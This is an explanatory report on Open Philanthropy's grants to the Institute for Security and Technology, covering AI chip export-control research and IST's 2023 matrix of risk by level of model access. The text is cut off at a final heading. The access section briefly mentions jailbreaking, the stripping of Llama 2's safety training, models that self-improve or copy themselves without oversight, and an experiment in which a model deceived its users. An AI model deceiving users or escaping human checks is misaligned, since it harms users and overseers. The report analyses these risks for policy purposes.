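# Open Philanthropy's Funding of AI Work at the Institute for Security and Technology

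## The funder, the think tank and who paid for what

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is a nonprofit think tank in California that works on security problems created by new technology, including ransomware, communication between nuclear powers in a crisis and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Its published list of grants includes one for IST's AI work, a grant of $240,597 in March 2025 for research on how the United States enforces its export controls on AI chips (the rules that require a licence to sell such chips abroad, or forbid the sale). IST also credits Open Philanthropy with supporting a second project, on protecting AI models from theft, but doesn't give the amount.

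IST's best-known AI paper had a different funder. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) describes how the risks of powerful AI models change as more people gain access to them. Brammer thanked the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy focused on AI and data science, for funding it.

### The funder

Open Philanthropy's staff choose grantees and recommend grants, but most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, so "Open Philanthropy funded" is shorthand. For example, Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* page records an April 2025 award of $11,510,081 over two years that Open Philanthropy "recommended". Despite the similar name, the recipient is a separate think tank from the Institute for Security and Technology.

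Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, an essay published in October 2025 under the name Open Philanthropy, sorts the funder's AI grants into three groups. The first group supports work that makes AI capabilities and risks easier to see, such as tests of dangerous skills or public data on computing power. The second funds technical or political safeguards, and the third funds training for people. The essay's examples of safeguards include think-tank research on enforcement mechanisms built into chips and on protecting model weights from theft. Both of IST's projects with this funder fit in the safeguards group.

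In the essay, Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate work in 2023, roughly $9–15 billion, as they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies roughly $450–750 million for AI safety and security, and the funder concedes that a large share of it comes from itself and Good Ventures.

Open Philanthropy's $240,597 grant to IST is much smaller than some of the others it lists under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". These include $2,995,207 in general support for the Centre for the Governance of AI and $5,423,018 for an AI governance initiative at Oxford, though there is also a grant of $18,548 for a dashboard. The IST grant pays for one named piece of research rather than general support for the institute.

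### The think tank

IST was formerly called Technology for Global Security, or Tech4GS. Hewlett Foundation's *Institute for Security and Technology* page still uses that name in its entry for a $400,000 cybersecurity grant of February 2020, which describes the organization as "part think tank, part incubator". IST's present mission is to bring technologists and policymakers together on security problems, mainly through working groups. It invites people from AI companies, universities, government and other think tanks to closed meetings, supplements these with surveys and interviews, and has its own staff write up the results. Members do not necessarily endorse everything in the final text, and some prefer not to be named.

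IST's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) reports 83 convenings in 2023, and its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports 65 in 2024. The later report also shows 2024 revenue of $3.7 million and expenses of $4.6 million. The shortfall is less alarming than it looks, because a $1 million contribution meant for 2024 arrived in the last days of 2023 and accounting rules put it in that year. Open Philanthropy's $240,597 equals about 5 per cent of IST's 2024 expenses.

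Most of IST's large donors gave money for cybersecurity work. Grantable's *Institute for Security and Technology* page, which draws on US tax filings, records $8.9 million in grants from 13 funders between 2020 and 2024, including $3.7 million from the Craig Newmark Foundation.

The AI work is older than the current interest in chatbots. IST dates it to 2017 in *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* (2025), and much of the early effort went into nuclear weapons: what happens when militaries build AI into the systems that warn of an attack and carry a leader's orders. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc* page lists a 14-month grant from June 2021 on technological change and nuclear stability, with command and control among its subjects. IST's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) points to a partnership with the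 forecasting site Metaculus on AI and nuclear weapons. In February 2023 IST published a report on AI in nuclear command that proposed four kinds of confidence-building measure:

- giving up AI in certain weapons and military systems
- agreeing standards and norms for trustworthy AI
- improving lines of communication
- training policymakers and diplomats

Carnegie returned to the subject in December 2025 with a 24-month grant for a programme that will teach 25–30 mid-career nuclear specialists a year about AI.

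### Models, weights and access

IST's later AI work focuses on who can get access to foundation models, which are large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that are trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks. Training produces a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

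Many developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to the model and receive answers. The developer can monitor use and limit or withdraw access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Once copies are out, the developer has no practical way to recall them. In early 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers case by case, but Brammer recounts that the weights leaked online one week after Meta began taking requests.

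### Who paid for the 2023 report

There is good evidence that the McGovern Foundation paid for the access report. Brammer names no other funder in the acknowledgments, and IST credited the foundation again in its 2023 annual report. In February 2024, IST published *Announcing New Philanthropic Support for IST's AI Foundation Model Access Initiative*, in which its chief executive, Philip Reiner, said of the project that "we would not have been able to do it without their support".

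None of these gives an amount. Cause IQ, another site that compiles tax filings, lists a $400,000 McGovern grant to IST to "accelerate multi-stakeholder coordination" on the risks of open-source AI. This is probably the grant in question, since the wording closely fits the access project, but the listing does not name the report.

Brammer thanks the foundation for money that allowed IST to "continue" the project, which suggests that work had begun before the money came, but does not say who paid for that earlier work. That earlier period cannot have been long, since the working group, surveys and interviews took about six months and so started around the middle of 2023. When the foundation extended its support in March 2025, IST's *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Renews Commitment to Supporting IST’s AI Risk Reduction* (2025) described two years of work with the foundation's backing, which,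 taken literally, covers the whole period. An earlier funder remains possible, but nothing in these documents suggests it was Open Philanthropy.

The nearest connection is through Elizabeth Seger, one of the report's 15 named contributors. She was also the lead author of a 2023 paper on open-sourcing from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy funds. Such overlaps are common in a field as small as AI policy, and they do not amount to payment for a report. Meta, then a leading publisher of open-weight models, also appears among IST's supporters for 2023. Brammer nevertheless found that most of the risks grow with access, which makes it harder to explain the report's conclusion by its donors.

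The McGovern money continued to fund what IST now calls its AI Risk Reduction Initiative. Its staff took the risks from the 2023 report one at a time, beginning with malicious use and with companies' failure to follow rules. The 2025 renewal was for work on AI systems that take humans out of decisions. IST reports that this work has influenced industry, but its annual reports are written for donors and need careful reading. In the 2024 edition, IST cited an Anthropic representative for the claim that IST's work had "partially inspired" the company's public tracker of its voluntary commitments. The *2025 Annual Report* (2026) omits "partially" and describes the tracker as "inspired by IST's work".

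### What Open Philanthropy and others paid for

IST announced the chip project on 28 May 2025. The project page, *AI Chip Export Control Initiative*, now refers to the funder as Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name.

The second project is the SL5 Task Force, named after Security Level 5, the top of a scale for protecting model weights that researchers at RAND, a large US policy institute, proposed in 2024. The scale runs from Level 1 defences, which stop amateur hackers, to Level 5 defences, which would have to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. No AI developer has reached Level 5, and the RAND researchers concluded that nobody could with existing tools. IST says it incubated the task force "with support from Coefficient Giving" and gathered more than 100 participants, including security engineers from leading AI companies and data-centre operators.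 By the end of 2025 they had a first draft standard, with 43 security controls that build on the US government's usual catalogue. The draft concentrates on investments that take years to produce results and so have to start now if Level 5 is to be feasible by 2028 or 2029.

This project shows that Open Philanthropy's interest in IST extended beyond chips.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is a third donor with an interest in AI risk. The fund's *Initiative Committee* page lists $400,000 from Tallinn to IST in 2024 for "general support". The committee takes no applications, and Tallinn, two advisers and a few anonymous voters choose the recipients. They sometimes specify what a grant is for, as they did that year when they gave the Center for AI Safety $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce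 Department agency that runs US export controls. IST's grant had no such condition, so IST could have spent it on AI work, ransomware work or overheads such as rent.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's full list from 2019 to 2026 has no other entry for IST. Its 2026 round includes $34,000 from Tallinn and $405,000 from Moskovitz for Security Level 5, an organisation that appears to be the task force after it left IST.

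The McGovern Foundation and Tallinn both made direct grants to IST, which are easy to confuse with the money they paid into the AI Safety Fund, set up by AI companies and philanthropists. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing more than $5 million from that fund, and IST is not among them.

The table lists the grants and credits related to IST's AI work. It includes two smaller items from 2023. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported responsible AI development, and the Omidyar Network supported a study of generative AI and social identity.

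| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Carnegie Corporation | Not stated | Technological change and nuclear stability | Carnegie Corporation of New York |
| 2023 | Google.org | Not stated | Responsible AI development | IST, annual report for 2023 |
| 2023 | Omidyar Network | Not stated | Generative AI and social identity | IST, annual report for 2023 |
| Credited December 2023, announced February 2024 | McGovern Foundation | Probably $400,000 | Access to foundation models, including the 2023 report | Brammer; IST, announcement; Cause IQ for the amount |
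| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | $400,000 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| March 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $240,597 | Enforcement of export controls on AI chips | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2025 | McGovern Foundation | Not stated | Renewal, for work on AI that removes humans from decisions | IST, announcement |
| By the end of 2025 | Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving) | Not stated | SL5 Task Force, security of model weights | IST, annual report for 2025 |
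| December 2025 | Carnegie Corporation | Not stated | Training nuclear specialists in AI | Carnegie Corporation of New York |

The list is incomplete. IST thanked anonymous donors in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Its 2025 supporters also include the Future of Life Institute, Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge, all of which fund work on AI risk, and IST does not say what their money was for. Tax filings come out late, so they reveal little yet about 2025 grants, and older grants may be listed under the name Technology for Global Security.

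The funder's list could also omit any gifts to IST that individual donors made on Open Philanthropy's advice. By October 2025, its staff were advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving says that in this field they usually guide donors' independent giving rather than pool the money.

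## The 2025 grant for research on AI chip export controls

Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Chips are physical objects that customs officers can stop at a border, whereas code and research ideas cross easily. A government that controls chip sales therefore has some control over who can build advanced AI. Specialists call this approach compute governance, where "compute" means computing power.

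Open Philanthropy thought AI could cause catastrophic harm within about 15 years, through deliberate misuse or because people lose control of it. A funder with this worry has reason to pay for work on chip smuggling, because if fewer groups can get enough chips to train dangerous systems, governments have fewer developers to watch. Open Philanthropy had already recommended $50,532 for a workshop on compute governance ideas "that could reduce existential risk", and it recommended another $154,801 to the research group Rethink Priorities for work focused on security features in hardware.

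The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for the US controls and covers "dual-use" goods, which have civilian and military applications. BIS approves or refuses licences under the act, often after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, as American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls Balancing National Security and AI Innovation* explains.

Smugglers get around the licences. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. The range is wide, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, because Grunewald and Fist used a simulation to extrapolate from known cases. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the computing power for training that China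 acquired that year. Demand is strong because Chinese developers still rely on foreign hardware. Of 22 notable Chinese models whose training chips are public, only two were trained on Chinese chips.

The March 2025 grant paid IST to study why compliance with AI chip export controls fails and to design a better enforcement system. IST promised a "comprehensive framework" spanning several US agencies and involving foreign partners, and it also planned workshops. Philip Reiner and Steve Kelly, IST's president for technology and strategic stability, lead the project.

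### The open call

IST won the money through a request for proposals that Open Philanthropy issued in July 2024. Anyone could apply, and the call covered six subject areas:

- technical AI governance, including compute governance and the security of model weights
- government policy proposals, worked out in enough detail to debate and carry out
- policies for leading AI companies
- international governance
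- law
- strategic analysis and threat modelling

Research on chip enforcement fits the first two. The funder's examples of work it might support even included a paper called *Secure, Governable Chips*.

Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, which the funder suggested should take an hour at most. Those who passed this stage wrote a full proposal, and a staff member investigated the most promising proposals. On 16 October 2024 the funder announced that applications had overwhelmed its staff. It kept the call open but warned that it would now reject some proposals it would previously have taken forward. IST's grant came five months later. The funder aimed to reply within three weeks at each written stage, so IST probably had to meet the stricter standard, though it could have applied before October.

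### How the grant fits the criteria

The call listed six criteria. Open Philanthropy's one-paragraph published rationale for the IST grant does not discuss them individually, so any account of how IST scored is mostly inference.

Applicants had to explain how their work would make an AI catastrophe less likely or less severe. IST said it aimed to find out why compliance fails, improve enforcement, and keep chips from "malicious actors". These aims cover most of that explanation, but IST justified the work by US national security and competitiveness, and its announcement did not mention losing control of AI. Open Philanthropy presumably made the connection to catastrophic risk itself, since its call excluded work without major relevance to that risk.

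Besides its earlier AI work, IST had studied how to align American companies in biotechnology, quantum computing and energy with national goals in the competition with China. None of the earlier projects it cited in the announcement dealt with export enforcement. IST probably appealed to the funder because it had experience bringing officials and companies together. The call also favoured established institutions.

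Open Philanthropy wanted people with strategic judgement, who decide well under uncertainty and show their reasoning. Outsiders cannot tell how IST demonstrated this in its application.

The project had at least two foreseeable risks. Larger groups were already working on chip smuggling, and the government might change the rules while IST was studying how to enforce them. In May 2025, the month IST announced the project, the Trump administration scrapped the previous administration's main framework for AI chip exports. It is unknown whether IST had warned of either risk.

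The Institute for Security and Technology's project page lists a team of four, including two senior executives. The grant might pay for one or two researchers for a year and some meetings, which seems a reasonable price for a policy study. Judging its cost-effectiveness properly would require the budget and some measure of results.

The funder usually preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, with possible renewal once it had evidence of success. IST's $240,597 looks like a trial grant. It is near the bottom of that range if it covered one year, and below the range, at about $120,000 a year, if it covered two. The grant to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (a different body from the Carnegie Corporation) through the same call also looks like a trial. It was $443,732 over two years, or about $222,000 a year, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie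 Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)* (2025).

### The February 2026 memo

The project's one substantial publication is a six-page memo, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026). The memo draws on discussions in IST's working group to assess new rules for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China and efforts in Congress to restrict remote use of chips.

Until January 2026, BIS started from a presumption that it would refuse licences to sell H200s and similar chips to China. On 13 January it switched to judging each application separately. A seller must certify that its exports

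- will not materially delay orders from US customers
- will not divert chip-making capacity away from those customers
- will not take total shipments to China above 50 per cent of equivalent shipments for use in the United States.

The seller must also identify the users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. Finished chips from Taiwan must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States before going to China, which allows the US government to charge a 25 per cent tariff.

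The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but Tang and Tran cite an estimate that it is six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip Nvidia could previously sell in China. They also cite an estimate by "some researchers" that China could buy just under a million H200s under the rule, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. That is also about seven times the median estimate for smuggling in 2024. Licensing decisions can therefore matter much more than catching smugglers, which limits what even an excellent enforcement plan could achieve.

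Tang and Tran doubt that BIS can enforce the conditions once the chips are in China. Buyers can pass chips on or use shell companies to hide their identity, and civilian and military work there are hard to tell apart. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026), a Washington think tank that wants stricter controls, cites clear evidence that firms in China's military industry gained access to American computing power.

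They are equally sceptical of the rule's apparent aim of keeping Chinese companies dependent on American designs. Beijing was reportedly approving imports selectively and sometimes requiring buyers to buy Chinese chips too. They think the H200 would help Chinese developers through a shortage while domestic production grew. Actual sales may have fallen well short of a million. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China.

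### Rented chips and location checks

A Chinese company can also rent chips in a data centre abroad and use them over the internet, without importing anything. Cloud companies already measure each customer's use for billing and can cut a customer off, so rented chips are in some ways easier to control than exported ones. But customers can hide their identity by renting through intermediaries, and BIS's legal authority over cloud services is unclear.

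Tang and Tran warn that restricting one way of getting computing power may push companies to another. For example, they may buy older chips or turn to smugglers if renting becomes harder. The working group discussed stricter identity checks for users of the most advanced chips and easier access to other chips. Members thought this "quite doable" for data centres overseas, because the United States can attach conditions when it exports the chips. It can't attach conditions this way for data centres in the United States, because their chips aren't exported.

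Many proposals would make cloud companies report or check any customer whose use passes a threshold, but customers can stay below it by splitting their work. Suppose, with invented figures, that regulators want to know about any job that uses 10,000 chips. A customer who spreads the job over ten clusters, under ten names, uses only 1,000 chips in each. To catch the pieces, regulators must lower the threshold to 1,000. In general, if a job of size T can be split n ways, the threshold has to fall to T/n.

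The lower threshold also covers every university, start-up and company that lawfully rents between 1,000 and 10,000 chips. It is not sufficient on its own, because each piece of the forbidden job looks like a smaller lawful one. Cloud companies would also have to compare accounts by payment details, timing and how the work is organised, which means collecting more data on lawful customers. Some members of the working group replied that even a reduced threshold would affect few people, because ordinary research uses much less computing power than training leading models. That is plausible if customers split their work ten ways, but less so if they learn to split it a hundred ways.

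The group was more positive about location checks. Nvidia has software that can report which country a chip is in, though in early 2026 it seemed to work only on Blackwell chips. Early prototypes of such checks were accurate to within a few hundred miles, enough to distinguish China from Malaysia or Singapore, both alleged transit points for smuggling. They are less useful in Hanoi, about 100 miles from the Chinese border, where a strict check would flag lawful chips and a lenient one would miss smuggled ones.

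Members therefore saw location data as a way to decide where to investigate first, such as when a chip stops reporting or turns up in an unexpected country. Location data would do little about H200s sold legally to China, where the concern is who uses the chips and for what.

### What became of the framework

IST has not published its promised enforcement framework. Tang and Tran ask whether intelligence agencies are now best placed to support enforcement, but they do not answer the question or divide the work among agencies. In August 2026, 15 months after the launch, IST still described itself on the project page as "launching an effort". In late November, IST's export-control page showed one memo and one announcement. According to the memo, there was "more to come later this year", so the framework may still appear. IST may also have briefed officials in private, since much of its work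 takes place in closed meetings.

The rest of the public output is slight. In IST's *Q&A* (2025), published in August, Jennifer Tang discussed a deal that let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips in China if they paid the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. Tang warned that treating export controls as negotiable could weaken their credibility with allies and rivals. A month earlier, IST had welcomed President Trump's AI Action Plan for reflecting many of the issues it had raised in comments submitted in February 2025. IST submitted those comments before the grant, so they are not a result of it.

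Congress has meanwhile moved ahead on both subjects of the memo. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud services. Congressional leaders agreed to attach three other bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Another of the three, the MATCH Act, concerns chip-making equipment.

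The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, is also part of the package. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips that can show whether someone has diverted them. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that one permitted mechanism is a "periodic" audit, since a smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Industry groups opposed the bill, but Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the tracking was technically feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review story summarised by Newsroom America.

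On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the package for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the bills needed to join the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The bills are not yet law, but they will probably pass. IST cannot take much credit for the location requirement, because Cotton introduced the bill before the project had published any research.

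### What IST added

Other groups had already covered much of this ground. CNAS published its smuggling paper two weeks after IST announced its project, with six recommendations:

- stricter checks on customers by chip companies and their distributors
- a duty to notify BIS when controlled chips are exported or change hands
- software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China
- more intelligence on smuggling, shared with BIS
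- rewards for whistleblowers, and a right for private citizens to sue violators
- a larger BIS budget

Open Philanthropy has funded both CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works. Its April 2025 award to IAPS was about 48 times as large as IST's grant, though it covered all of IAPS's work. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sorts checks by whether they verify a chip's location, user or use, and explains how BIS could apply them. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* examines whether stockpiles of high-end graphics cards could undermine the controls.

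Next to this, IST's contribution is small. The memo's account of location checks is largely familiar from the earlier work. Its discussion of cloud thresholds and their harm to privacy is more useful, as is its point that loosening one control changes demand for everything else. IST offers no estimate of its own for smuggling or cloud use. The framework could still add something on cooperation between agencies, which CNAS covers only briefly, chiefly through a proposed joint team of Commerce and intelligence staff.

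### Whether chip controls work

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the British institute Chatham House, challenges the assumption behind all this research that better enforcement is worth having. It argues that export controls alone "will largely fail" to slow Chinese AI and give the United States more time. Smuggling is profitable and hard to stop. Developers can also make up for scarce chips with more efficient methods, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it released a strong model at a much lower price than its American competitors. And a country can benefit greatly from using smaller models throughout its economy, which doesn't require the best chips. Chatham House would keep export controls but add limits on large training runs and checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud.

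The usual reply on smuggling is that the United States has barely tried to stop it. CNAS calculated that the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double BIS's annual budget for enforcing export controls. Prosecutors have since shown that they can find large schemes. In March 2026 they charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion in chips. In CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), Jack Burnham of FDD describes the case as both a success and a sign of how much others have missed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but he acknowledged the smuggling before the Senate in December 2026.

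Enforcement does not address the point about efficiency, but more efficient methods also help developers who have plenty of chips, so they do not necessarily close the gap. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. The controls can therefore slow China's progress without preventing it from building strong models, and whether that counts as failure depends on the goal. Tang and Tran complain that Washington has never chosen among several possible goals, which include slowing China down, keeping AI chips out of its military, preserving an American lead and making Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Selling H200s makes some sense for the last goal but very little for the others.

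Enforcement also depends on funding. CNAS urged Congress to grant the White House's request to raise BIS's budget by 64 per cent for 2026, from $191 million to $313 million. Congress approved a 23 per cent increase, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, with several million dollars set aside for enforcing the rules on semiconductors. In July 2026 IAPS found that a small budget and outdated technology were still limiting the agency's checks.

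## The 2023 report on access and risk

IST published *How Does Access Impact Risk?* on 13 December 2023, at the end of a year in which powerful models became much easier to download. Meta had released Llama 2 in July for research and commercial use, and in December more than 50 organisations led by Meta and IBM formed an alliance to promote open development. Much of the public argument was about whether models should be "open" or "closed", terms that Brammer thought hid too much. Meta called Llama 2 open source, for example, but its licence made the largest companies pay and forbade anyone to train other models on it.

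Brammer replaced the two categories with seven levels of access, chose six kinds of risk, and rated each risk at each level. These 42 ratings, which IST calls a matrix, are the report's main result.

### How IST produced the ratings

The work took six months and followed IST's usual method of staff research, interviews, a survey and closed working-group meetings. The working group revised the matrix over many rounds of debate. Closed meetings let people from AI companies speak more freely, but outsiders can't check what happened in them. Brammer does not report how many people answered the survey, who proposed each rating or where members disagreed.

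The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST, industry and civil society contributors release report assessing risks* (2023) credits the 15 named contributors with peer-reviewing the report as well as contributing to it, so people who reviewed the report had also helped produce it. IST also mentions external reviewers but doesn't name them separately. In the same announcement, Jeffrey Ladish, one of the contributors, warned that nobody knew what models would be able to do a year later or how dangerous they would be.

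### The seven levels

Solaiman (2023), of the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, had already arranged the ways of releasing a model on a scale from closed to open in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. The paper used releases from 2018 to 2022 to define six steps: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website or app, API access, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases make a model easier for outsiders to audit and study, but give its developer less control over how people use it.

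Brammer acknowledged drawing on Solaiman's work. The new scale drops staged release, combines hosted access with simple API access and adds a level for published papers. It also divides API access and downloadable access into two levels each. The two download levels differ in whether users must register or apply first, a requirement called "gating". Solaiman had treated gating as a separate choice that a developer could combine with hosted, API or downloadable access.

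| Level | What outsiders can get | Example in the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fully closed | Nothing | DeepMind's Gopher, Google's Imagen |
| 1. Paper publication | A technical description, sometimes with details of training | None |
| 2. Query API access | The model's answers to their requests | "ChatGPT-2" |
| 3. Modular API access | Answers, plus some information about training or components | GPT-2, as a model opened in stages |
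| 4. Gated downloadable access | Files to download after registering or applying | Meta's OPT-175B |
| 5. Non-gated downloadable access | Files that anyone can download, possibly with some components missing | None |
| 6. Fully open access | Every component, free to download | BigScience's BLOOM, Mistral 7B |

Some of the examples are wrong. There was no "ChatGPT-2", and the footnote cites a paper on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019. Solaiman classed GPT-2 as a staged release that would now count as downloadable, so it fits neither Level 2 nor Level 3. GPT-3 would have been a better example for Level 2, because OpenAI first offered it through an API that only answered queries.

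Level 1 is also an odd step on the scale, since a developer can both publish a paper about a model and release the model. Brammer's account of who gains from papers is more useful. It places the main beneficiaries in a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to apply what they read but could not have discovered it themselves.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes grading access, with tiers of release that depend on evidence of safety, instead of a choice between open and closed.

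### The six risks

- **Race to the bottom:** developers cut corners on safety, security and ethics to release models sooner than their rivals.
- **Malicious use:** people use a model for fraud, disinformation, repression, attacks on infrastructure or conflict between states.
- **Capability overhang:** a model turns out to have abilities that its developer did not foresee, perhaps after someone finds a new way to prompt it or trains it further.
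- **Compliance failure:** developers or users ignore the laws, terms of use and technical safeguards that should govern a model.
- **Taking the human out of the loop:** a model makes decisions and acts on them without human checks, or improves or copies itself without oversight.
- **Reinforcing bias:** flawed design or biased training data lead a model to entrench existing prejudice and inequality.

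The next table lists every rating as it appears in the report's text. Upstream risk comes from the model and its developer, and downstream risk comes from what users do.

| Risk | Source | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Upstream | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Malicious use | Downstream | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
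| Capability overhang | Upstream | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Compliance failure | Both | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Human out of the loop | Both | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Reinforcing bias | Upstream | Medium-high | Low | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

### Why the ratings change

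Malicious use becomes more likely as attackers need less skill and money. At Levels 0 and 1, they would have to build or reconstruct the model themselves. An API lets them try "jailbreaking", or wording a request to get around the model's safeguards. Modular access shows them more of how the model works, and a download lets them alter it on their own computers.

The evidence for the high rating at Level 6 is an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200. This is strong evidence that safety training can't protect a model once its weights are public. But Llama 2 came with terms of use, so by Brammer's definitions it belongs at Level 4 rather than Level 6. The same method should work at any level where people can get the weights. Screening may deter a few attackers at Level 4, but the experiment still suggests the ratings for Levels 4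 and 5 are too low.

Compliance failure and taking the human out of the loop have the same ratings because both depend on whether the developer controls the model. Up to Level 3, the developer keeps the model and can enforce the rules and cut off anyone who breaks them. Screening preserves a little of this control at Level 4, and by Level 6 the developer has none.

Brammer says the ratings for taking the human out of the loop are the working group's best estimate, since no known study had found such an outcome. The report cites a 2023 experiment in which a model deceived its users without being instructed to. That is evidence of what a model could do, but it doesn't show that a downloaded model is more likely to do this than one behind an API.

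The ratings for capability overhang depend on whether an unforeseen ability appears, whether it could cause harm, and whether the developer would deal with it in time. A published paper raises the risk slightly, because the developer can't control what readers do with it. It falls again with API access, where the developer can watch users, and rises sharply when people can modify the model out of the developer's sight.

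The working group also believed that outsiders discover most unforeseen abilities by examining models after release. This fits poorly with the low rating for fully closed models. If so, the developer of a closed model has probably missed some abilities that could cause harm later if the model leaks or goes into a product.

The risk of a race to the bottom depends on how much rivals can learn from one another. They learn little from a closed model or a query API, and more from a paper or modular access. A downloadable model gives every company the same starting point, so each must beat the best free model to stay competitive. Brammer assumes a "winner takes all" market, in which a widely adopted model takes profits from its competitors. If several companies could share the market, a company that fell behind for a few months would lose less and have less reason to skip safety tests. Free models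 might even weaken the race by reducing the profits at stake.

The report describes an "all-out race" among leading labs in 2023. Most of those labs were selling access through products and APIs, which the report rates low for how much they add to the race. This suggests that openness was not the race's main cause.

Bias is the exception to the general rise, as it peaks at Level 2. Its ratings depend mainly on how many people rely on a model and how well outsiders can examine it. ChatGPT already had millions of users, who saw only its answers. Modular access has fewer users, but they are more expert and may spot bias and report it. Downloadable models have fewer users still, because running one takes more resources. Fully open models are the easiest to examine, but Brammer judges that one problem cancels most of that benefit, which is that developers can't find people still running an old,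 biased version.

A paper gets a low rating for bias because it can reveal its likely causes. When a developer publishes a paper and also sells API access, it is unclear whether the paper's low rating or the API's high rating applies. Presumably the high rating does, since the paper does not reduce the number of users.

### What the ratings can support

The five labels are ordinal, so they rank risks without measuring the distance between them. A reader can't tell whether moving from medium to high means 10 per cent more risk or ten times as much, or whether a high risk of bias is as bad as a high risk of malicious use. An average of the ratings for a level would therefore mean little.

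Brammer doesn't explain how likelihood and severity combine in a rating. Brammer also treats risk as greater where there are unknowns. This is a reasonable precaution, but it makes the ratings harder to interpret, because a high rating may reflect either good evidence of danger or a lack of evidence.

The risks of malicious use, capability overhang, compliance failure and taking the human out of the loop all rise at the downloadable levels for much the same reason: the developer loses control of the copies. The agreement between these rows is therefore closer to a single finding than to four independent ones.

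Brammer considers the number of users when rating bias but ignores it when rating malicious use. An API with millions of users also reaches more people who want to cause harm, and they need no special hardware, whereas an open-weight model may be useless to someone who lacks the computing power or skill to run it. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, gives the example of the Cybertruck bomber, who had used ChatGPT. *Beyond Release* examines how the scale of access affects a developer's ability to manage risks.

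The matrix omits benefits because the project aimed to reduce harm. Brammer describes the benefits separately, including better cyber defence. A model that finds software flaws can help people repair them as well as exploit them, but the rating for malicious use covers only exploitation. IST left the balance between attack and defence to a separate project.

A high rating therefore does not mean that releasing a model does more harm than good. It also does not show how much a release adds to what people could already do, an omission that became critics' main objection. Brammer raises that comparison for published papers but does not apply it to the ratings for downloadable models.

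### The case for structured access

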